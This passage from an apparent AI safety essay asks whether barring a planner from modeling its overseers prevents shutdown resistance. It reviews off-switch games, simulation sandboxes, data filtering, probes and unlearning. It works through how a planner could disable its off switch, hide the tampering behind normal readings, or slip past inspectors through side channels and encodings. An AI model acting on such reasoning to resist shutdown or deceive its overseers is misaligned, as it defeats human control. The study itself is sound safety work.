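$$0.98^5 \times (0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 95) \approx 40 \text{ points},$$

which is less than the 43 for leaving it alone. A planner with only a halt-rate model would still disable the switch, and its developers would probably catch it. A planner that could predict the response would be deterred, unless it had a way to hide what it had done. Suppose it could spend 10 steps disabling the switch while keeping all the readings normal, and that this always worked. That would be worth about 74 points, so it would choose concealment.

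One argument for the ban is that it could make resistance to shutdown clumsier and easier to detect, even if the incentive to resist remains.

But concealment does not strictly require a model of the overseer. Evolution strategies, the algorithm that behaved honestly only in the simulator, try out variations on a policy and keep those that score well. The method has no representation of a supervisor, yet it found the policy that fooled one. Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier experiment in which a learner found inputs that defeated a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. These systems found their tricks by trial and error, over ten million steps in the simulator task. In a laboratory, the failed attempts would appear in the log, and technicians would presumably step in after seeing the first few. With an agent model, however, a planner might be able to deceive its overseers on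 the first attempt.

Language models sometimes express a desire to avoid shutdown, as Thornley notes, but they have read a great deal of human writing about it.

### Reasons to defer

So far, modeling the overseers has only made a planner more dangerous. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason it could also make one safer. The paper analyzes a game between a human and a robot that aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. The robot has a possible action that is worth $U$ to the human. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

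Suppose the action is a new firing schedule that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the technicians and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the technicians know which it is and choose sensibly, waiting is worth 6, because they allow the good schedule and block the bad one, so the robot does best to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, the robot never gains by bypassing the switch, and it strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

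The result depends on how the robot models the human. If it treats her as "an ordinary part of the environment" who presses the switch at some fixed rate, waiting is worth some fraction of $U$, and the robot does at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. With a 50% chance of a halt, waiting for the technicians is worth only 1, so the robot would bypass them. A halt-rate model predicts a fixed rate of this kind. The robot gains by waiting only if the human's choice depends on whether the action is good.

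For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived its incentive to wait:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how fast that chance rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because halts depend on $U$, and the second is what it would lose if they were unrelated to $U$. The robot's incentive to defer therefore shrinks as it becomes more certain and as the human becomes less reliable. In the firing example, suppose the technicians choose wrongly 20% of the time. Waiting is still worth 4. But if the robot is 99% sure that the schedule is good, waiting is worth 7.9 and acting is worth 9.8, so it bypasses them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues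 give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that in their game, the robot's only source of information is whether the human presses the off switch. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

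A ban on human modeling removes this reason to defer. The furnace planner's objective is fixed as the number of dense samples, so it has no uncertainty about the objective that a halt could reduce. To defer as in the game, it would need an objective that refers to what the technicians want, and a model of how their halts depend on what they want. The ban forbids such a model because it represents human preferences and predicts behavior from them. The proof would also hold if a reliable machine pressed the switch, but the planner would still need to believe that the machine had information about the planner's objective that the planner lacked. Developers who adopt the ban therefore have to rely on indifference of the kind Orseau and Armstrong studied, or on the planner being unable to interfere.

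### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The reason to defer is weaker when the human doesn't see everything. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the AI and the human different information and kept the assumption that both want the same outcome. In their example, an AI writes code to delete files from a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the human knows the version, and only the AI knows whether it wrote legacy or modern code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

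| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better, with an average of 7/4, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even an AI with exactly the same goals as a rational human will sometimes act without asking.

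Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer without loss if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI knows. If the human knows only some of it, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the best plan is for the AI to defer on only one of its two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send the human a limited message can also make it defer less often, though if it can send everything it knows, it can always defer without loss.

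As in the file example, the planner and the technicians in the laboratory have different information. The planner sees the gas pressure every minute, and the technicians see the linings. Even a planner built to serve the technicians might sometimes do best by acting without them. These results assume ideal play, a single round, and free human feedback. Garber and colleagues also cautioned that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, so the highest-scoring plan isn't necessarily the one people would prefer.

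### How far a system without human models could scale

Garrabrant and Shah disagreed in 2021 about how long a ban could be useful. Shah was fairly comfortable with a STEM system only somewhat smarter than people because he thought a system has to model its overseers to turn on them successfully. He worried that much more capable systems would end up studying people in their search for resources, and that such a system might learn about people very quickly and then act against them. He thought people could at least hope that a system whose reasoning they had overseen throughout was really trying to do what they wanted.

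Garrabrant replied that he did not want to use such systems forever. He gave a deliberately silly example of a plan: use one to turn Jupiter into a computer and invent brain scanning, then run an idealized decision procedure built from simulated people. He said the approach postpones the problem, because human values have to get into the future at some point. Shah said he was fine with postponing it and agreed that nobody needs the most intelligent system possible. He began to say that something still worried him, but dropped the point.

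Shah's claim that betrayal requires a model of people seems right for a first attempt in an unfamiliar situation, but it is too strong for resistance in general. A planner can disable a switch using only the halt rate, and evolution strategies learned to fool a supervisor without representing one. Garrabrant's reply also depends on developers stopping in time. Clumsy resistance would help them do so, because catching a planner disconnecting a relay would show them that it counts halts as losses. A planner with a good enough agent model might leave the relay alone until it could disconnect it unnoticed, and its developers would see the same log as they would from a planner indifferent to halts.

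## Can training data and environments be cleared of the signs?

A planner with a good enough model of its overseers could hide its resistance, so developers have reason to keep it from building that model. The most direct way is to withhold the evidence it would need. Developers can do this strictly, by training the system only on the rules of a game, or loosely, by deleting some records from a real laboratory. Stricter methods leave fewer traces but teach the system less about the problems people want solved.

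### Games and mathematics

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was given the rules but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. In the question period after the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant cited Go as a case where a system can do without a model of humans. He thought methods resembling self-play might extend to mathematics and perhaps physics, and Shah added that the physics would have to be simulated. Donald Hobson, an audience member, suggested that such methods suit problems a computer with unlimited power could solve by trying everything. Go is such a problem because its rules determine who has won.

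Self-play data contains no record of halts. If an engineer stops the training run overnight, the next game still starts from an empty board, so even a halt-rate model would have nothing to learn from. The remaining signs of the overseers are the choice of game and its fixed features, such as the size of the board.

Self-play supplies an opponent, so the program has to choose moves by anticipating the replies of a player that is trying to win. A planner trained only on furnace logs may have no procedure for predicting something that pursues a goal, but a self-play system starts learning one in its first game. A procedure learned on Go boards probably wouldn't carry over to predicting furnace halts, though one learned across thousands of different games might. Tasks without an opponent, such as proving theorems, avoid this problem.

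The main drawback is that the system becomes less useful. Garrabrant could imagine people turning the question of how to build a quantum computer into mathematics, but he didn't know how to get from such a system to, say, reliable brain-scanning technology. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as evidence that some superhuman science is possible without modeling people. He would still have bet against getting good scientific reasoning in general this way, because learning to reason from people is so much easier than rediscovering reasoning through something like evolution. Garrabrant agreed that the evolutionary route has its own safety risk, since a system that learns to reason independently may do so in ways its developers can't follow. He didn't claim to know whether that risk was larger than the risk from human models.

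### Generated worlds

Kumar and Garrabrant's somewhat looser suggestion, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, is a virtual world generated by a program. For the laboratory, a program could invent 10,000 furnaces with different walls, heating elements and ceramics, and score the planner on simulated density. They also noted that some safety methods designed around human feedback might still work if an algorithm gave the feedback instead.

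Generated worlds still contain signs of their programmer. If the program draws each furnace's wall thickness evenly from 10 to 50 cm, the thickest of 10,000 walls will on average be only 0.004 cm under 50, so the planner can locate the cutoff almost exactly. But the planner can treat a cutoff that never moves or reacts as a law of nature, like the 60-second interval between readings. The program can also leave out halts altogether.

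Leaving out signs such as halts makes the planner less robust. A planner that has never been halted might mistake its first halt for a broken heating element and apply more heat when the power returns. Designers can prepare it by simulating random halts, but then it learns how often halts occur. If they also simulate different staffing patterns, it has the same reason to track whether staff are present as a planner built for 20 laboratories.

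### Cannell's simbox

One ambitious proposal of this kind fills the simulated world with inhabitants. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Jake Cannell, 2022) describes a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, for testing before release whether AI agents would treat others well. The agents grow up in a simulated society, where they cooperate and compete until one becomes powerful enough to choose between, for example, reviving all the others at the cost of its own life and ruling the world alone. Human judges score the result. The test fails if the agents know they are being tested, so the simbox has to hide its overseers.

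Cannell's proposal hides the signs mainly by keeping the agents ignorant. They live in a primitive or fantasy world, with magic in place of technology, and have no words for computation or simulation. They are born and die inside it, and for the riskiest agents, at most a score leaves the simulation. Cannell argued that a mind can only use the knowledge its world offers, so Einstein raised in a village around 400 BCE would at best become a Plato and more likely a farmer.

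The simbox allows models of humans and other agents, since its inhabitants model each other all the time. It is meant only to keep them from applying those models to the people outside. Some of Cannell's suggestions would make that harder. He thought humans might enter the world as avatars to guide early training, which he called "divine intervention". To save computing power, he also considered letting copies of one agent in different worlds share what they learn. Those agents might learn almost 100 times faster than expected, and might dream about things that happened to their copies.

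Cannell dismissed agents waking up and hacking their way out as bad science fiction, and worried more about religion. An agent that expects a god to reward good behavior after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges learn little from its good behavior. He observed that human societies had repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife with divine judgment, though Confucianism and some Greek philosophy gave him hope. He proposed writing belief systems for the agents in which no god judges them on how they treat others.

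This seems to me to weaken the case for relying on ignorance. People who had never heard of computation have often believed in hidden overseers. They had lived among other minds, so they already had the agent models that such beliefs require. The simbox's inhabitants would certainly have these models too, though the furnace planner might not.

Some critics thought that an advanced AI could easily guess that its world was a computation running inside another one. Another objection was that the safety of a possible superintelligence can't depend on it never discovering a true fact. Cannell conceded in a footnote that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime of observations. He thought this would take about as much computing power as a whole civilization has, and that its operators would notice. He also restricted his claims to agents of about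 human level, and with that restriction his position is fairly reasonable.

A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Blog post review*, agreed that godlike agents were the wrong threat to plan for, but found the test hard to build. A simulated village might expose many kinds of psychopathy, but showing how an agent treats outsiders takes a larger society and more computing power. Agents in a world with few resources might be less ambitious than they would be in ours. In a world with apparently vast resources, an agent might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation could not deliver. The reviewer guessed that the simulation would probably shut down. The agents would learn nothing from a shutdown, but if the operators let the project fail, the agents would have evidence about the simulation. The reviewer was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were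 their top priority, but expected the approach to fail by default because of high computing costs or inadequate testing.

### Filtering real data

Developers who need a system that knows the real world can start with real records and delete what they don't want it to learn. Experiments on language models show that this can work well for removing knowledge of a particular subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their strictest filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final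 phase and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. Always picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, a trace left by the people who wrote the questions. The researchers therefore also used a version that excluded the questions three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, where the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

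Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on biology texts. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but did not help the filtered models recover the missing biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They thought an attacker's main obstacle might be getting good data, since the tests and texts used in the study had cost others more than $200,000 to make.

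But the filtered models could still use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this. Every defense they tried failed when an attacker combined further training with supplied abstracts.

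In newer work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to keep them ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering the data of very large systems.

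Two of Rathi and Radford's other findings are less encouraging. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well for filtered models as for unfiltered ones. The filtered models therefore still had the information, though they may not have used it. But when Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, those that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The researchers suggested that the models were separating what they had seen in training from what they hadn't. A planner trained on a log without halts might likewise recognize a halt as something missing from its data.

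The other finding is that a filter should look for text that improves a model's grasp of a subject without containing any knowledge of it, and for small fragments, which can teach a lot. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

In both experiments, most of the knowledge came from documents or words that a classifier could pick out. Traces of overseers are spread much more widely. In the 1,000 hours of furnace log, 20 hours had halts and 300 had a warm room. Deleting the 20 halts leaves 282 warm hours, so the planner can still learn that something warms the room at certain times. Deleting the warm hours as well removes 30% of the log. The remaining cool hours still include seals that someone replaced and firings that someone chose, and the gaps between those hours follow the staff's working week. O'Brien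 and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A planner could build a model of its overseers from patterns across the whole log, so their success with biology is weak evidence that filtering could prevent this.

### Making interventions less informative

Instead of deleting traces, the technicians could change how they intervene so that each halt gives less away. They could hide their working week behind sham halts, for example. All 20 of their halts fell in the 45 staffed hours of the week. Add 80 more at hours that a computer picks at random, and about 41 of the 100 halts now fall in staffed hours, compared with 27 expected by chance. The evidence for a weekly schedule drops from 38 bits to

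$$100\left(0.41 \log_2 \frac{0.41}{0.27} + 0.59 \log_2 \frac{0.59}{0.73}\right) \approx 7 \text{ bits},$$

which is less than the 15 bits it takes to single out one schedule. But the evidence keeps accumulating. At four sham halts for every real one, the schedule becomes the better explanation at about the 41st real halt instead of the eighth, and by then the laboratory has spoiled 164 extra batches.

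Sham halts delay the planner in learning a hidden-cause model, and with it the agent model and human model. They don't prevent it from learning a halt-rate model, and they make halts five times as common, so the planner gains more by disabling the switch. Decoys could also backfire in another way. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the models often did better on the biology tests, perhaps because the false texts still drew their attention to the subject.

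Instead of using sham halts, technicians could delay each real halt by a random time of up to a week. That would hide their working hours completely, but a technician who sees a lining start to crack needs to call a halt immediately.

When a fixed mechanical rule causes the halts, such as an interlock that cuts the power at 1,400 °C, the planner can learn the halt rate but has no adaptive cause to find. While the rule stays fixed, it keeps the planner from inferring either an agent or a human. However, the planner can learn the limit exactly, run one degree below it, or find recipes that keep heat away from the sensor. If engineers respond by revising the rule, they reveal that something is adapting, and by the earlier estimate an agent model can become the shorter explanation from the third revision. They could hide the revisions by training a new planner after each one, using only the logs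 since the change, but they would lose all the older data.

Removing halts from the training record could block all four levels, at least until the planner runs real furnaces. But it would introduce the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about, in which dangerous recipes look safe. The planner may also notice the gap. Suppose 30 of 200 runs went above 1,450 °C and the developers deleted them. If the planner can work out from the rest of its data that 15% of runs should get that hot, the chance that none of the remaining 170 would is about one in a trillion. This would be strong evidence that something selected its data, but wouldn't show what did so or why.

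These methods are all limited because a halt corrects the planner only if it depends on what the planner did, and that dependence lets the planner learn about the overseer's judgment. Overseers can choose how much to reveal, but they can't oversee the planner without revealing something.

### Hiding facts from a stronger learner

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano worried mainly that hiding information was "security through obscurity", the computer security term for protecting a system by keeping its design secret. The design stays the same while attackers improve, and the protection fails once one of them works it out. A ban on modeling humans that relies on hiding traces of them has the same weakness, because the hidden facts don't get harder to infer as the learner improves.

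Christiano contrasted this with hiding a secret key. A well-designed cipher is secure even if everyone knows how it works, because the key is a random number too long to guess. He sometimes hoped for something similar in AI training, where other AI systems would take part and make the process too complex for the learner to predict. Those systems could improve as the learner did.

The same distinction suggests a better use for randomness in the laboratory. The technicians' existence and weekday schedule are fixed facts, which the planner needs to discover only once. If the technicians draw the hour of tomorrow's inspection by lottery, that hour is more like a key. Suppose the planner needs six hours to disconnect a relay and an inspection during that time would reveal the work. With one inspection at a random hour each day, the planner has about a 25% chance of being caught, however well it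 understands the technicians. More inspections raise the chance, and only the result of the lottery has to stay secret.

Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He thought hiding information might be worth revisiting if other approaches failed, but he was not "that desperate yet". His objection is strongest against permanently barring a system that keeps improving from modeling humans, and weaker if developers plan to use a system of limited ability for a while and then stop.

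Garrabrant relied on such a limit when he and Hobson discussed iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a system on how people break problems into parts. He hoped that people could follow an algorithm so reliably that the system would learn the algorithm and little about them. Hobson objected that there would be side channels, or unintended routes for information, even if the people were only solving equations. (A person's habitual order of steps might be one.) Garrabrant agreed that side channels would exist in theory and be worrying in the limit. But he thought the system might monitor itself for them, and that developers might get something great out of it before the side channels interfered. Hobson accepted this.

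Neither of them said how capable a system could be before side channels mattered, and the furnace case suggests that the threshold depends on the level of inference. A simple learner could find the weekly schedule after eight halts. A much stronger learner might still miss that the halts protect the furnace linings, because inferring this takes adaptive overseers, varied recipes and a procedure for modeling goals. Garrabrant's hope is therefore more plausible for agent models and human models than for a halt rate, but a halt rate alone is enough to give a planner a reason to resist.

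### Deployment brings the traces back

All these restrictions apply to training, but a system that acts in the world keeps receiving new evidence afterward. Suppose developers train the furnace planner entirely in generated worlds without halts. In its first week in the real laboratory, a technician halts a furnace, the room warms up and a batch fails. Even if the developers have stopped training the planner, it may keep the readings in memory and reason from them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did something similar when they answered questions from abstracts. An attacker had to collect biology texts to restore those models' missing knowledge, but the planner would observe new halts during its ordinary work.

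The planner might also learn faster than the earlier calculation implies. If varied training has taught it that only 16 weekly schedules are common, it needs four bits instead of 15 to single one out, and it can do so by the third halt.

Developers can limit this by erasing the planner's memory. If the 20 halts came over 20 weeks and its memory were erased each week, it would usually see about one halt, or roughly two bits of evidence, between erasures. With so little evidence, it could at most model the halt rate, provided that its training data held nothing more. But it would also forget that the second furnace's gas valve has been sticking since March. Engineers could list such faults for the planner, but their changes to the list would be traces of people too.

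They could also keep the system away from the furnaces. It would answer questions about simulated ceramics, and people would carry the answers into the laboratory. The system would then see no halts, but people would have to state every useful problem precisely enough for it to solve without knowing who wanted the answer. The questions could also reveal what happened in the laboratory. If the technicians asked about cooler firings a week after each cracked lining, a system that remembered the questions could learn which of its answers had caused trouble.

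Cannell planned a final training run outside the simbox after tests had identified a good design. He wanted the resulting system to learn what people value and help them get it, so his agents would be ignorant of their overseers only during the tests. Once the system had real power, its safety would depend on whether it had learned to care about others.

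## Can a system be barred from forming a model of its overseers?

If developers can't keep signs of overseers out of a planner's data, they could instead limit what the planner can infer from those signs. The furnace planner would still see every halt and every warm room, but its design would stop it from representing whatever causes them, or would allow only a crude representation.

### The behaviorist genie

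Yudkowsky proposed a design of this kind, the *behaviorist genie*, which is allowed to model minds only through an approved class of models. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. According to Arbital, "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day who thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky hoped that this one restriction would reduce several dangers besides manipulation of the programmers. The AI couldn't simulate a person in enough detail to make the simulation conscious, and it wouldn't reason about distant superintelligences like those in Christiano's short programs. A poor understanding of its own mind would also make it harder for the AI to improve itself. Yudkowsky thought the AI could still achieve important things by understanding materials and machines, but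 that most of the problem of controlling it would remain.

For the furnaces, developers might approve only a table that gives the chance of a halt at each temperature, with no column for the hour or staff. The planner would then always choose cooler runs, as it did with the halt-rate model. If halts happen only when technicians are in the building, the laboratory gets two fewer samples from each night run, but the planner doesn't learn to run hot while nobody is there.

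One of the two ways Yudkowsky sketched to build a genie is a system that monitors itself, detects when a modeling problem might become a problem about minds, and sends that problem to the approved models. Such a system might rewrite its own code, so its designers would also have to make sure that it kept the restriction when it did. To notice that it is about to model a mind, the system also needs some account of its own thinking, but the genie is supposed to understand itself poorly because a planner could reuse its own planning procedure to predict its technicians. Garrabrant thought that a system might be able to direct its own computing effort without referring to itself, but he was unsure.

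The other design doesn't use self-monitoring. Engineers use only algorithms they understand, the system never improves itself, and people approve each new subject before the system may model it. They wouldn't approve subjects such as how to influence a programmer. Yudkowsky thought this might mostly work if the system never modeled an unapproved subject, even by accident, but he worried about the labor. He imagined a system that tries to start modeling a new subject involving humans every second. If each check took five minutes, 300 reviewers would need to be working at all times. The design also suits neural networks poorly, because engineers understand the algorithm that trains a network much better than what the network has learned.

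### Things that people partly shape

Either design needs a reliable way to tell when the system is modeling a human, which is probably the hardest requirement. Yudkowsky counted modeling anything that humans partly affect. He expected less trouble with alien civilizations, because nobody can see any, so leaving them out shouldn't damage the rest of the AI's world model. In the laboratory, technicians warm the room, replace the seals and choose the recipes, so a detector that flagged whatever they affect would flag almost the whole log. Flagging only detailed models of thought would miss the on-off variable $z$.

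*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) discusses the general problem of making an AI ignorant of one subject, such as what is in your basement, while it still predicts everything else in the world. Yudkowsky suspected that simple methods would lead the AI to build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but played the same role. He also imagined a good mathematician that must never learn whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because their sum, nine, shows that 333 is divisible by nine. It would also need some way to avoid learning the answer when asked to multiply 3 by 111.

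The furnace planner could just as easily find a substitute for its technicians. A good model of the room's temperature will include a heat source that comes on for nine hours each weekday, and halts in the earlier log were far more common in warm hours. Even if it is barred from modeling technicians, the planner could therefore learn a hidden-cause model with only physical terms, in which the power is less reliable while the heat source is on.

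Yudkowsky added that most practical exclusions could be looser than this, since they don't require a system to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about one subject. A planner might be safe enough if it knows when the power tends to fail but can't work out how to deceive anyone. Developers would then have to decide how much knowledge is too much, as they would with Shah's scale from 0 to 10.

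### Christiano's objections

In a comment beneath the Arbital entry, Christiano gave two reasons to set the idea aside until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about. The first was that the restriction would make AI much less useful. He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss for the sake of safety. He thought they would do so only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. Yudkowsky himself called the restriction very severe, because understanding minds would help an AI work out what people want. This objection has held up well, because developers have since put most of their effort into language models, which learn from human writing.

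Christiano also doubted that the ban would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. In his view, trouble at that point would be a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm anyway. The furnace examples partly support him, since a planner with only a halt rate already has a reason to disable its switch, though its attempts would be easier to catch. His objection is strong against relying on the ban alone but weaker against using it as a second line of defense.

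### Which thoughts inspectors can tell apart

Garrabrant's main reason for the ban, which he reached only after *Thoughts on Human Models*, is that inspectors could enforce it. He thought they might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. A ban on manipulation alone would require them to tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones, which may involve nearly the same computation. For example, a planner can use the same prediction of how a technician will read a temperature chart to make the chart clear or misleading.

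Garrabrant's argument applies better to human models than to agent models. He expected training to produce tangled code in which nobody can locate the parts that pursue goals, and inspectors might be unable to tell whether such code was reasoning about agents.

Shah replied that overseeing a system's reasoning teaches it about its overseers, whereas feedback on results alone, such as the number of dense samples, can teach it almost nothing about them. He guessed, with a number he admitted making up, that judging the reasoning of a physics system would multiply its information about humans by ten. For a sales or marketing system he guessed an increase of about 1%, since the task already teaches it so much about people. Overseeing reasoning therefore undermines the ban most in physics and engineering, where it is most practical. Shah conceded that he hadn't appreciated this at first, but he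 still thought overseeing reasoning was the better bet.

Enforcing the ban can give the planner feedback on its reasoning. If inspectors find a model of the technicians in the planner, and developers train the planner until the inspectors stop finding it, that training rewards whatever the inspectors fail to notice. If developers instead scrap the planner and start again, they apply only the weaker selection pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

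### A test with an adversary

Garrabrant wanted something like a method developers can use in credit scoring, where they test whether a second program can determine an applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring network, then train the network to prevent it. In the comments on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano described the general form, in which an adversary tries to extract facts about a forbidden subject from a model's internal states and developers train the model so that the adversary fails.

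The check works for race because race varies between applicants and the adversary doesn't see it directly. If the adversary guesses well about new applicants, the information came from the network. Developers could test for staff presence in the same way. Suppose technicians visit the furnaces in 100 of 200 test hours, chosen by lottery. An adversary without access to the planner would guess about half the hours correctly. If an adversary that reads the planner's internal states gets 180 right, those states contain information about staff presence, though perhaps only because they record the room temperature.

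General facts about people don't vary in this way. Christiano pointed out that nobody can run the whole training process many times in worlds where humans are different. Developers could instead train the adversary to answer questions about humans, but it may then learn the answers itself. If it outputs that technicians get careless late in a shift, developers can't tell whether this came from the planner or from the adversary's own training. Developers could limit the adversary's time or computing power so that it can't learn much, but then the planner might have learned the facts and easily obscure them.

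A simple code can hide a fact. Suppose the planner stores two yes-or-no values, each "yes" half the time, and a technician is present exactly when the two differ. An adversary that examines the values one at a time cannot detect the technician, but a later layer can by comparing them.

Developers could avoid part of the difficulty by simulating 1,000 laboratories, half with overseers who protect the linings and half with overseers who save power, and asking the adversary which kind of overseer each planner faced. This would test only for overseers that developers know how to simulate. Christiano said other considerations mostly put him off the approach, but he was still interested in whether anything like it could work.

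### What probes have found

Researchers already use a simple version of the adversary, called a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some fact from a model's internal states. Probes seem to read facts about users from language models easily. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes probes for a user's demographic group, which the user stated only some of the time. The probes reached 100% accuracy in the first half of the layers of every model tested. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti in which probes for gender, race and socioeconomic status scored up to 0.995 from indirect cues, where guessing scores 0.5. Researchers can sometimes trace such an inference to individual neurons, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does for a model that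 predicts "male" after a user mentions lifting heavy weights.

High probe accuracy may be weak evidence that a model represents the attribute being probed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reexamined probes that read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Meta's language model Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94–98% of the time. A classifier given only short strings of text from the conversations, with no access to the model, was right 92–98% of the time. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores don't settle whether the model represents them. This is an empirical example of Christiano's difficulty with a well-informed adversary.

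Garg's remedy is to compare each probe with a floor, the score that simple inputs already allow, and a ceiling, the best score that all the inputs allow:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Suppose a probe of the furnace planner's states detects staff presence with 90% accuracy, the clock and room temperature alone give 88%, and the whole log would allow 95%. Then $U$ is about 0.29, so the planner's states add only a little information beyond the clock and room temperature.

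A low probe score can also mislead. Garg trained small transformers on numbers alone, so they are closer to the furnace planner than any language model is. Each example contained several studies of the same effect, and the network had to estimate the effect without being told how much the true results varied between studies. A probe for that variation scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0.76 was the best score possible from the data. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell to 0.34, but the best possible score also fell, to 0.40, so the network still recovered about 85% of what could be inferred from the data. Someone checking that the network had no estimate of the variation might have mistaken the lower score for good news.

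Probes can also miss a representation because researchers look for it in the wrong terms. Garg reports that a simple probe of the Othello network for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, worse than the 80% that comes from knowing who placed each disc and ignoring the flips. When researchers instead asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, the same type of probe was right 99% of the time. A search for "technician" in a furnace planner could fail for the same reason if the planner instead represents something like "times when heat is risky".

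Other tools run into both of Christiano's problems. Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's internal states in words. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), these descriptions often reflect information from the describing model more than information from the model being described. The other problem is concealment. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. Tools that read internal states helped an auditor guess the secret, but it worked better to write the beginning of an answer and let the model complete it. Auditors could not do this with a furnace planner that outputs only temperatures and gas flows.

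### Knowledge that returns

If inspectors find a model of the overseers, developers could try to remove it by *unlearning*, which means adjusting a trained network until it performs badly on a chosen subject. In most experiments, the knowledge comes back quickly. In *DurableUn* (2026), researchers gave unlearned models 50 steps of further training on 200 examples of unrelated public data. Accuracy on the material the models had been trained to forget rose from 2.8% to 43.6% for one method, from 3.7% to 11.3% for another and from 1.1% to 22.2% for a third. With the method that *DurableUn* introduces, accuracy fell from 4.0% to zero.

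*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few examples from the forgotten subject, or related to it, fully restored what the models had lost, while irrelevant examples did not. Training on material about cyberattacks also restored knowledge of biology, and vice versa. Every new halt would be a relevant example for the furnace planner.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that no unlearning method it tested, including its own, withstood 200 steps of deliberate retraining. But it also found that reapplying the same adjustment after retraining repeated the removal with little compute. The laboratory could do this after each round of training because it controls the planner's weights, though it would have to know which adjustment still worked as the planner changed.

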